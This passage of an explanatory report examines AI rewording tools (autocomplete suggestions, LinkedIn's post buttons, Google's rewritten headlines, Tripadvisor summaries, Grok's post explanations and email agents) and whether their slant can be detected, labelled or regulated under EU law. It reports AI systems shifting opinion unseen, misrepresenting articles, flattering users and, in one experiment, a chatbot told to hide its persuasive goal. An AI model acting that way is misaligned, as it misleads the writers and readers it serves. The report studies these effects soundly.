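Inline suggestions leave no original to compare with the final text, because a suggestion can replace a thought before the person writes it down. Most writers who received slanted suggestions in the autocomplete experiments considered them balanced. Researchers found the shift only because they had a control group that wrote unaided. A company could make the same comparison by switching suggestions off for a random group of users, but an outsider can't.

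LinkedIn relied on its members to check what its AI writing tools produced. When it introduced a tool for drafting posts, it described the model's text as a foundation to "review, edit and make your own", according to *LinkedIn Rolls Out Generative AI Tools to Write Posts* (2023). Its button for improving posts that members had already drafted then ran for more than two years. Ryan Roslansky, LinkedIn's chief executive, said that this button was less popular than he had expected, according to Entrepreneur. He explained that members risked a backlash if a post looked AI-generated. That risk also gave members who used the button a good reason not to mention it.

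LinkedIn dropped the rewriting button at the end of July 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that a proofreader replaced it. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, the company also removed the rewriting tool from private messages. LinkedIn says the proofreader corrects members' words without changing their voice. If so, it should cause fewer accidental shifts, because models shifted the student essays about self-driving cars much less when asked to correct grammar than when asked to rewrite. Nobody has published a test of the proofreader itself.

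LinkedIn's new "seems like AI slop" button lets readers report a post. LinkedIn then privately notifies the post's author and shows the post to fewer people. A million people had clicked the button by late August, according to Fortune (2026). But the button catches posts that sound machine-written, so readers will not report an edit that reverses a post's opinion in a natural voice, even though they will report a lifeless edit that preserves it.

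Withdrawing LinkedIn's old AI editing button may make shifts in opinion or tone harder to study. When the button did the editing, LinkedIn could compare the draft with the result, but it has no draft for a post that somebody polished in ChatGPT and pasted in. The detection company Pangram flagged about 40 percent of LinkedIn's long posts as fully AI-generated, and if the button was unpopular, much of that text probably came from other programs.

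Message-tone tools work similarly on private text. Google's *Improve your Chat messages with Refine* describes one for Google Chat that shows the refined message above the draft and changes nothing until the user clicks "Replace". This is good design because the sender can see both versions when choosing, but it protects the sender more than the recipient. If "I'm against moving the deadline" becomes "I have a few thoughts about the deadline", the sender reads the softer sentence knowing what they meant, but the recipient can't tell from it that the sender opposes the move.

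### Translation

Translation defeats the best test in the table, which is comparing the new version with the original. Even when the two are side by side, people who need a translation usually can't read the original, and the author often can't read the translation, so each has to trust the model. Without the leftover note, for example, English readers would have had no way of knowing that CopyCop's translation of a Russian article had been given a conservative slant.

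Outsiders are better placed to notice a slant in a translation because they can compare it with the original. Many people read both languages, and anyone can run the same passage through several translation systems to see whether one of them writes "regime" where the others write "government". The fact that outsiders could catch a slant is not evidence that translation systems have one.

### Headlines that Google wrote

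In March 2026, The Verge reported that Google was testing AI-written headlines in its search results. One Verge headline said that a reporter had tried the "cheat on everything" AI tool and that it "didn't help me cheat on anything". Google cut this to the name of the tool. Like the reframed account of the Harnley street closure, the shortened headline contains no new words. The Verge wrote that it almost sounded like an endorsement of a product the publication does not recommend (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

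Another headline, on Microsoft renaming its Copilot products, became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that its model had generated this headline from text on the article's page (*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, 2026). Search Engine Journal says the article never used the phrase. Both accounts can be true if the model paraphrased the text, which is what a publisher would worry about.

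None of the rewritten headlines that The Verge found carried a notice that Google had changed them. Google called the test small and said it had no plans to roll the feature out, though it will run similar experiments. But Search Engine Journal points out that Google had used similar language about AI headlines in Discover, the news feed in its phone app, before making them a regular feature in January. One of them, "US reverses foreign drone ban", promoted an article that reported the opposite. Google says these titles name trending topics, not articles, but CJR notes that they look like headlines and often link to a single story.

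Journalists caught these cases because they know their own headlines. Any reader who opens the article can also see the original headline, but if searchers click as rarely as Upworthy's visitors did, nearly everyone who sees a rewritten headline sees only that version.

The reported cases are also easy to notice, since even one headline that reverses its article looks wrong. A system that consistently made headlines slightly kinder to one party would produce no single example worth reporting. Nobody has measured whether Google's headlines favor one party, although collecting thousands of headlines with their articles would be simple because both are public.

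### Hotel summaries and a flaw in the measurement

*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026), a study presented at the US Federal Trade Commission, compared Tripadvisor's AI review summaries for 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews of the same hotels. Quan and Shen scored the tone of each text with VADER, an automatic tool that rates text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

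The gap was widest for hotels rated around 2.5 to 3 stars and shrank toward zero for five-star hotels. It was also wider for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that training makes models agreeable, so they soften complaints, especially when they have little information. If that is right, the summaries are too positive about the hotels that travellers most need warning about.

The average gap is 1.3 times its standard deviation, so by the formula above, about five hotels would be enough to detect it. An ordinary traveller is still unlikely to notice it, because checking one short paragraph means reading the hotel's reviews on the same site. The average hotel in the study had 107 reviews, which would take more than half an hour to read at 20 seconds each.

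Much of the gap may come from VADER, however. The tool adds up the scores of a text's emotional words and converts the sum s into

score = s / √(s² + 15)

which flattens out as it approaches 1. Suppose that four guests write happy reviews with s = 8 and a fifth writes a complaint with s = −4. The happy reviews score 0.90 each and the complaint −0.72, so the average is 0.58. A perfectly fair summary, with praise and complaint in the same proportions, has s = (4 × 8 − 4)/5 = 5.6 and scores 0.82. That is a gap of about a quarter of a point, slightly more than Quan and Shen found, from a summary that softened nothing.

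The same arithmetic produces their pattern across star ratings. The gap grows to 0.37 if half the guests are happy and half complain, and vanishes if all of them are happy. The arithmetic doesn't explain the wider gaps for hotels with few reviews, so models may still soften complaints somewhat. When other researchers had models summarise single product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which made the summary less favourable than the review. Quan and Shen list their reliance on VADER among the study's limits. A better test would have people check whether each common complaint in the reviews appears in the summary.

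### What Grok adds to posts about abortion

X's "Explain this post" button looks like the most transparent product in the table. The post stays on the screen, readers know the explanation comes from xAI's Grok, and X publishes the instructions. Grok adds context without changing the post's words, so any slant has to come from its choice of facts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the feature with 78 tweets about abortion from their 2016 collection, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life. Each tweet came from a different account and was still online. They gave Grok 4.1 Fast the published instructions and a link to each tweet, and let it search X and the web. They requested five explanations per tweet, each consisting of three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. They then had GPT-5.4 label each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

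When the tweet was pro-choice, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the tweet's side and 10 percent opposed it. When the tweet was pro-life, more than half supported its side and only 4 percent opposed it. Using a statistical model that accounts for similarities among claims about the same tweet, the researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38. The gap in opposition was much smaller, at 4 points.

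Grok therefore leaned mainly by agreeing with one side. Its explanations of pro-life tweets gave supporting facts, while its explanations of pro-choice tweets more often gave neutral background. Neither kind of explanation looks odd by itself, so the lean is easy to miss. A reader who recorded one claim per tweet would need about 65 tweets from each side to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size.

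### One line in the instructions

The instructions contain four guidelines for a good explanation. Tsirtsis's team repeated the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. The guideline that limits Grok to relevant context made its claims more neutral, and the one that asks for scientific studies made them less neutral, but neither could account for the gap.

One guideline calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", and adds that Grok should remain objective. ("Based" is internet slang, popular on the American right, for saying what you think no matter whom it annoys.) Including this line greatly increased the number of pro-life claims and reduced both other kinds. It also added 0.20 to the gap in support (interval 0.11 to 0.28). Without it, neither gap was statistically reliable.

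This is stronger evidence than the gap itself. The tweets were the same with and without the guideline, so differences between them can't explain why the gap nearly disappeared. Such differences might explain the original gap, because even a fair explainer would have produced one if the pro-life tweets made more claims that facts can support and the pro-choice ones were slogans.

The instruction doesn't mention abortion. Presumably Grok treats the pro-choice position as the mainstream narrative and challenges it. Whoever wrote the instruction may have foreseen this or may never have thought about abortion, and the audit can't show which. The same instruction might push the other way on a subject where Grok considers the conservative view mainstream, but the researchers tested only one topic.

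They also had few tweets, all about ten years old. The interval for the gap is so wide because asking for five explanations of each tweet adds claims but not tweets. A model did the judging, guided by 15 labelled examples, one of which appears twice. Some facts are labelled in these examples as taking a side. For instance, a research finding that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain until after the sixth month counts as support for abortion. A "pro-life claim" in the results can therefore be a true and relevant fact, and the audit did not check whether Grok's claims were accurate.

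The result may not hold for later versions of Grok either. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July, using conversations about abortion with invented users. The average stance score of answers to "strongly liberal" users fell from 9.2 to 4.4, but it stayed at about 5 for "moderately liberal" users. Each average is based on a few dozen answers, and answering a question is a different task from explaining a post. Still, if a model changes every few months, audits of it need repeating about as often.

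### How much do published instructions reveal?

Tsirtsis's team could do this audit only because X publishes the instructions. Quan and Shen could measure Tripadvisor's summaries but could not remove a line from the prompt to see whether the gap closed.

However, publishing system prompts depends on the company's good faith. Igor Babuschkin of xAI has said that the company deliberately leaves Grok's system prompts open so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. In July 2025, after Grok produced antisemitic text, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. The programmer Simon Willison points out that this line does not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts.

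X also uses Grok where users never see it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that when X switches on the relevant part of its ranking system, Grok attaches 13 annotations to every post in that part, including a label for political inclination such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only to track statistics and doesn't affect recommendations, and the rest of the published code is consistent with that. But X has not released Grok's instructions for what counts as left or right, so nobody outside the company can repeat the abortion test on the labels.

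### Agents that write for their users

An agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions for its user. Since June 2026, most paying ChatGPT users have been able to let it write and send email from a connected Gmail or Outlook account, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. In August, OpenAI added a plug-in for Apple's Messages app that can read, summarise, draft and send texts, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Some of this is writing from scratch, but an agent is rewording when it turns "tell her I can't make it" into three warm sentences or condenses a friend's long message into a line. If both people use agents, a model edits the message before it is sent and again before it is read.

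The main safeguard is the request for approval. When OpenAI introduced Operator, an earlier agent, it said the program should ask before sending an email, Futurism reported. ChatGPT also asks by default before sending a text through Messages, but users can turn this off. The Daily Wire quotes OpenAI's warning that doing so "removes your final chance to review a message before ChatGPT sends it as you".

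OpenAI does not offer the permanent "Always allow" setting to members of employer-managed workspaces. Agents that a company builds for its own staff also need human approval by default before they send or change anything, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. But the person who builds such an agent can set these actions to "Never ask", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. This removes the approval step for everyone who uses the agent.

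People are unlikely to complain when an agent sends a hundred messages that are each a little more agreeable than the sender would have been. They usually do complain about a text that goes to the wrong person or gets a date wrong, which is the kind of mistake OpenAI's warning would bring to mind for most people. Close friends might notice the change in manner, but strangers on LinkedIn don't know how the sender usually writes. Whether agents' messages lean in any direction is unknown, and outsiders would struggle to find out because the messages are private.

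### From hardest to easiest

This section ranks settings by how many people could notice a slant: the writer, the reader, and an outsider who looks for one. The order is a judgement, and the evidence for it is uneven.

1. Agents that send without approval are the hardest case, because the user doesn't read the message, the recipient has nothing to compare it with, and outsiders can't collect it. This rests entirely on argument. With approval switched on, agents belong with message-tone tools.
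2. Inline suggestions come next. Experiments have measured how seldom writers notice a strong slant, but with assistants that researchers had slanted on purpose. That real products would be just as hard to catch is an inference.
3. Message-tone tools leave a draft that only the sender sees. Experiments show that writers accept most of what a model gives them, though with political paragraphs and not with messages to colleagues.
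4. "Improve my post" buttons are slightly easier, since the results are public and the platform can keep the drafts. Researchers have measured large shifts by feeding posts to the same kind of model, but not on LinkedIn itself.
5. Translation would come first for a reader who knows only one language. It ranks lower because so many other people can check it. This too is argument.
6. AI-written headlines sit one click away from the original, and publishers have every reason to look. Reported cases show that they can mislead. Whether they lean is unmeasured.
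7. Review summaries carry a label, and the reviews are there to read. The gap in tone is measured, but the measuring tool may have produced much of it.
8. "Explain this post" is the easiest to catch, with the post, the label and the instructions all in view, and its slant on abortion is measured. Even so, it took researchers 1,170 claims to establish that slant, and a user who pressed the button on a single post would have seen three plausible sentences.

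## Can people or software tell, and do labels help?

Software is now very good at recognising text that a model wrote, but less good at recognising text that a model edited. It can also roughly estimate how much the model changed. These methods don't show which way the edits shifted the text's opinion or tone, which matters most for persuasion. Measuring that usually requires testing the tool that did the rewording instead of the text.

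### How detectors work

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each word. Machine-written text is usually more predictable than human writing. The difference is less clear when a model polishes a person's draft, because much of the wording is still the writer's.

Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025), in *HLPD*, adapted this method to revised text. They paired human-written texts with versions by GPT-3.5 and trained a scoring model to give the human version the higher probability. To test a new text, their software draws alternatives for each of its words and computes

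d = (score of the text − average score of the alternatives) / (standard deviation of the alternatives' scores)

If a text scores −210 and its alternatives average −200 with a standard deviation of 5, then d = −2. The text is less human in style than its alternatives, so the software flags it if the threshold is closer to zero than −2.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled texts. They include Pangram's commercial detector and EditLens, a free one that scores how heavily a model has edited a text.

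The best general-purpose models now need no special training for this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, simply asked models who had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the researchers works for Pangram.)

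### Why edited text is harder to flag

Those figures don't apply to text that a person wrote and a model revised. Desai's team compared the two kinds of text in a smaller sample of 860 documents. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) makes the same comparison for scientific papers, using a detector that takes an image of the page as input.

| Detector and material | Fully generated text flagged | Edited human text flagged |
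|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, mixed genres (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 81% |
| ProseLens, same documents (Desai and colleagues) | 93% | 48% |
| SnapJudge, ordinary prose in papers (Huang and colleagues) | 88% | 71% |
| SnapJudge, mathematical proofs (Huang and colleagues) | 84% | 31% |

None of these detectors flagged a purely human text in its test, so the misses result from a setting that strongly favors avoiding false alarms.

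Language models also leave different traces when they edit a text than when they write one. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in human, generated and edited texts. The vocabulary of generated texts was two standard deviations more varied than that of human texts, and their words were more evenly spread. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and the spread slightly less even. A simple classifier using these features rated a random generated text as more likely to involve AI than a random human one 97 percent of the time. For edited texts, the figure was 80 percent.

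EditLens, which analyzes the words themselves, did much better. It detected 91 percent of the edited texts and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the human ones. But the edits were heavier than a light polish, since the prompts specified changes to 30 to 70 percent of the text. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is also far too high for many uses. If a teacher checked 200 human-written essays at that setting, EditLens would wrongly flag about ten.

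Dates can mislead detection, because a model can rewrite an article from 2015 and leave the date in it. Claude Opus 5.5 normally recognised about 80 percent of reworded human texts, but only 35 percent when its output cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models.

### A hit or a false alarm?

Whether a detector is right to flag a lightly polished text depends on what the flag is supposed to mean. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Llama 2 made "extremely minor" edits to human texts. ZeroGPT then flagged 32 percent of them, Pangram 43 percent and GPTZero 65 percent. The paper counts these as false alarms because people wrote the texts. One of Huang and colleagues' detectors flagged 33 percent of more heavily polished texts from the same collection, and they count those flags as correct.

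Desai and colleagues could not score Pangram on edited text because the tool applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Their collections, however, count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including some texts in which the model changed about 2 percent of the words.

The choice of definition affects writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of academic abstracts that a model had refined within publishers' guidelines, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. The detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI rewrites that had been run through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine text, so honest polishing was much more likely to be flagged than deliberate evasion. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that the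 commercial detector Originality.AI wrongly flagged 8 percent of human-written Arabic articles, but 88 percent once Mistral or Gemma 3 had slightly polished them.

Detectors' "mixed" verdicts, the natural label for edited text, are less reliable than their "AI" verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and also accepted less confident verdicts. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that professional editing by people changed the output of publicly available detectors.

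Detectors can also do worse on the open web than in tests. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set EditLens to flag 1 percent of human text and ran it on web pages from before 2022, when machine-written pages were rare. It flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 such pages. Even strong detectors can disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated.

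### How well people do

Most people can't reliably recognise machine-written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), Americans read a policy message written by GPT-4o. Among those not told who wrote it, 31 percent thought AI had, 39 percent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who often use language models for writing can accurately judge whether a text is AI-generated. But finding such judges takes effort, since only four of ten candidates passed both of the paper's screening tests.

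Both studies used text that a model wrote from scratch. A model's edits are presumably harder to notice, because an edited post still contains the writer's own opinions, anecdotes and some of their phrases.

### How much did the model change?

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, estimate the amount of editing word by word:

S = Q × M

Here Q is the share of words that the model changed, M is the average size of those changes from 0 to 1, and S = Q × M is the total change. Suppose a model swaps half the words in a 200-word letter for near-synonyms, with M = 0.2. Then S = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it instead leaves 180 words alone and adds 20 new ones, with M = 1, then S = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The two letters have the same S, although the second is far more likely to contain a new argument.

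The detector has to estimate these numbers without seeing the original. Given a random edited word and a random unedited one, it scores the edited word as more likely to be edited 88.5 percent of the time. It is better at estimating how widely a model edited a text (Q) than how heavily it changed each word (M). Its estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.88 for Q and 0.64 for M, where 1 is perfect.

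Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss some of the worst edits. Bao and colleagues score each kept word 0 and each inserted word 1, but a deleted word gets no score because it is no longer in the text. The reframed report on the Harnley street closure left out the shop owners' petition and added nothing, so its S would be exactly 0. A harmless grammar correction would score higher. A score near zero therefore doesn't rule out slant, and even a correct verdict of "AI-edited" isn't evidence of it.

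### Recognising a slant and undoing it

Models can also look for the slant directly. In September, Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested whether they could find a known change of framing and undo it. Liu started with 60 English news articles of 180 to 260 words and listed the facts in each. A model, GLM-5.2, then made nine altered versions of every article, 540 in total, with instructions to keep all the facts. It changed one of three things at three strengths:

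- **Word choice:** two, four or six words that carry a judgement.
- **Agency:** who is the grammatical subject, for instance "police dispersed the crowd" or "the crowd dispersed".
- **Order:** which facts come first, from one small move to a reorganised article.

Each change favoured or disfavoured a particular person or group. Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6) then read the altered articles without the originals. They had to identify the kind of change and its direction, then use their own answers to write a version with as little framing as possible.

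| Model | Named both kind and direction correctly | Saw a problem in an unaltered article | Facts kept (1 = all) | Changes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 13% | 17% | 0.84 | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 13% | 25% | 0.83 | 6.8% |
| Kimi | 31% | 75% | 0.84 | 5.4% |

Kimi detected the most changes, but it also flagged three quarters of the unaltered articles, so its diagnosis of any one article is unreliable.

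Correctly identifying a change hardly helped the models reverse it. They reversed 75 of the 1,052 changes (7.1 percent) whose kind and direction they had both named correctly, compared with 4.9 percent of the others. Even this small gain may not come from the identification, because stronger changes were easier both to recognise and to reverse. Changes of order were the hardest to reverse, with 1 to 4 percent reversed. Turning on the models' extended reasoning made no consistent difference.

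The test is harsher than it looks because a model often can't work out the original presentation from the altered one. If the altered article quotes the mayor before the protesters, nothing in the text shows that the original quoted the protesters first. A rewrite could be fair without restoring the old order, and Liu's scores would still count the change as unreversed. The test also didn't use the strongest models available. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a "make this neutral" button to undo such changes.

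### Testing the tool

A slight shift in opinion is much easier to detect by testing the tool than by examining a single text. The tester runs several hundred texts through the tool with the same request, scores each text's stance before and after, and averages the differences. Shan and colleagues used this design to measure changes in style, subtracting each original's features from those of its edited versions. Tsirtsis and colleagues used it to measure changes in opinion.

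Suppose a tool moves posts about a new tax an average of 3 points toward support on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points across individual shifts. One post might go from 40 to 58 and the next from 62 to 47. Of 400 posts, about 224 would move toward support and 176 away from it, so someone who compared only a few posts with their rewrites would probably notice no pattern.

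The uncertainty in the average is about ±1.96 × 20/√n for n posts. If the measured average comes out at 3 each time, the 95 percent intervals are:

| Matched pairs | Average shifts that fit the data | Could it be zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −36 to 42 | Yes |
| 25 | −5 to 11 | Yes |
| 100 | −1 to 7 | Yes |
| 400 | 1 to 5 | Unlikely |

The posts have to be different ones and come from both sides of the issue in known proportions, because the average depends on the texts as well as the tool.

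Adding more pairs doesn't remove an error that is the same in every pair, such as a classifier scoring politeness as support. Having people score some of the posts would help catch this. Another check is to swap the names of the parties in every text and run the test again. If the tool only makes posts more polite, it should change both sets in the same way.

Such a test can't settle a complaint about a particular post, though, because nearly half the posts in the example shifted in the opposite direction to the tool's overall lean.

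### Labels that name AI as the author

If readers can't recognise machine text, a label could tell them, and some laws now require one. But learning that AI was involved doesn't seem to make a message less persuasive. The messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues argued for policies such as paying college athletes, and raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The 1,601 participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human expert had, or nothing. Nearly 95 percent of those with the AI label believed it, but their opinions moved as far as those of people with no label. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0. (The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI.)

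Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in conversation. In a July experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy using facts and hide that goal. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, but learning that the chatbot was hiding its goal may have mattered most.

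### Telling people that the model is against them

Information about a model's politics can also weaken it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. Beforehand, they saw one of four screens:

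- **Blank:** agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **General notice that AI systems may be biased:** the result was practically the same as with the blank screen.
- **Notice that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party:** agreement fell by 0.93 points, so the model was 23 percent less persuasive.
- **The same notice plus political details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman:** agreement fell by 0.86 points, a reduction of 28 percent (interval 16 to 40).

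In the last version, Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Trump's inauguration and saw him with Trump. People who saw this version wrote more to ChatGPT and argued back more. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, including one not to invent evidence, so they were resisting because of what they had been shown about Altman, not because ChatGPT wrote differently.

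### Why some warnings work

A notice seems to work when it gives people a new reason to resist, such as a hidden goal or loyalty to the other party. AI authorship is evidently not much of a reason. The plain label added nothing in the British experiment, partly because almost everyone already knew they were talking to AI, but a label also made no difference in Gallegos's study, where most unlabelled readers did not know who had written the message.

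Warnings about flattery don't fit this pattern as well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it. But they remained about as convinced that they were right, and were no more willing to make amends. People may find it harder to resist a chatbot that agrees with them than one that opposes them, because they have nothing to argue against.

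The same may be true of writing assistants, since a suggestion appears as a possible next sentence in the writer's own text rather than as someone else's argument. This could explain why Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warnings did not protect writers. But their experiment was also small enough to miss a modest reduction in the suggestions' effect, so warnings could have worked as well for writers as they did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's conversations.

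None of these label experiments used reworded text. A reader who sees "edited with AI" under a friend's post doesn't learn whether the edit had a hidden goal or favored a political side, so the label will probably do little to counter a slant. Labeling some posts could even make readers more likely to believe slanted posts that have no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which warnings on some disputed items made people believe the unmarked ones more.

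A more useful label might state which way a tool tends to shift opinion, for example that it makes posts about gun control more favourable to it. Matched texts could supply that information, and such a label would be closer to the notices that worked. But it would also make some readers distrust posts that the tool had left alone or improved. Resistance had a similar drawback in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, where the more participants resisted ChatGPT, the more firmly they kept a belief that most economists consider wrong.

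## What do the law and the makers' safeguards require?

Even a label that named the direction of an edit would not show whether the edit was acceptable. Someone who writes a furious email to a colleague and asks a model to make it civil has chosen the change, sees the result, and will probably be glad of it later. If the mail program made the same change on its own, the colleague would read the same words, but the writer would have lost the chance to decide whether to sound angry.

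### Where help ends

Whether a rewording helps or manipulates depends mainly on who chose its direction, whether the people it affects know about it, and whether they would accept it on reflection. A change can be harmless even if the writer didn't choose it or know about it. For example, hardly any writer would object to a phone silently correcting a typo.

Readers can also use rewording tools. Suppose a separated parent uses one to remove insults from the other parent's messages. The reader chose the change and knows about it. The sender may not know, but has little reason to complain as long as the tool preserves the dates, requests and refusals. If "I won't agree to this" arrives as "I'd like to talk about this", the tool has changed the sender's stance as well as the tone, and both parents could be worse off.

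Whether writers would accept an edit on reflection is the hardest of these to check, because people approve edits they dislike in principle. A better check would be to tell writers which way a tool usually slants text and then ask whether they still want its version.

### A standard based on citizens' deliberation

People rarely agree on which way a model should influence opinion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) therefore compare a model's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a process they consider fair. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens takes an opinion survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then takes the survey again. If a model moves opinions in the same directions as the poll, the researchers take that as initial evidence that its influence is legitimate.

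The experiment used 65 policy proposals from four American polls on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots. 4,088 Americans rated some of these proposals, talked to one of six models, and then rated the same proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, while a control group chatted about travel.

Answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots, counting moves in either direction. Some of this is the normal variation seen when people answer the same question twice. The six models had similar effects. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too, and the control group showed no such pattern. But the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the polls had narrowed by 0.31 points. Hewitt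 and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

The researchers also raise several objections to their own standard. Somebody has to choose a poll's briefing material, so no poll is free of bias. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. A model with better information might be right to move people the other way.

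Another weakness is that a correlation stays the same when the same amount is added to every change. Suppose that a poll moved support for three proposals by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points, and a model moved it by +0.5, +1 and +1.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model pushed each proposal a full point higher and reversed the direction of the first change. A slanted editor is worrying because of this kind of uniform push, so a test for one should also compare the average changes.

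The standard also fits rewording less well than conversation. Unlike deliberation, a polish button can change only what people appear to think. If a deliberative poll had raised support for a carbon tax, a button that made every post more favorable to the tax would move expressed opinion the same way, but its users would not have considered any arguments.

### One button under EU law

The European Union has detailed rules that might apply to slanted rewording. For example, a large platform might have an "Improve my post" button that makes posts about a new tax more favourable to the tax by an average of 3 points out of 100. The platform may have asked for this slant in the system prompt, or may not know about it.

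The main law is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. An amending law changed the timetable in July 2026. That law postponed the duties for high-risk systems but withdrew nothing that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments. Large platforms also have duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

| Provision | In effect in December 2026? | What it means for the button |
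|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5: ban on manipulation | Yes, since February 2025 | Probably no breach without significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 50: machine-readable marks | Yes, for older systems since 2 December | The output usually needs a mark |
| AI Act, Article 50: telling readers | Yes, since 2 August | Seldom applies |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55: general-purpose models | Yes | Duties for the model's maker; whether they cover slant is disputed |
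| AI Act, Annex III: influencing elections | No, from 2 December 2027 | Applies only if influencing votes is the purpose |
| DSA, Article 34: systemic risks | Yes | Disputed |

### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

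A hidden slant that the platform chose might well count as deceptive, and some writers would not have published the slanted version if they had known. The main obstacle to applying the ban is the harm requirement, because making one post 3 points more favourable to a tax does nobody significant harm. But the ban also covers harm to groups, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. A regulator could argue that thousands of slanted posts before a referendum harmed the voters as a group. It would need evidence of that harm, which existing studies of rewording don't provide.

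### Marks for software

Article 50 of the Act requires companies that offer AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or altered. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One way to mark text is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model, Claude.

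A tool is exempt from the marking requirement if it only assists with standard editing, or if it doesn't substantially alter the text or its meaning. Correcting grammar and translating count as standard editing, according to *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the law firm William Fry's summary of the official guidelines. Summaries need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change meaning, style or structure.

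The button's rewrites would usually need a mark because they change the style even when they keep the meaning. LinkedIn's new proofreader probably doesn't need one if it only corrects members' words. The exemption for translation presumably covers only faithful translations.

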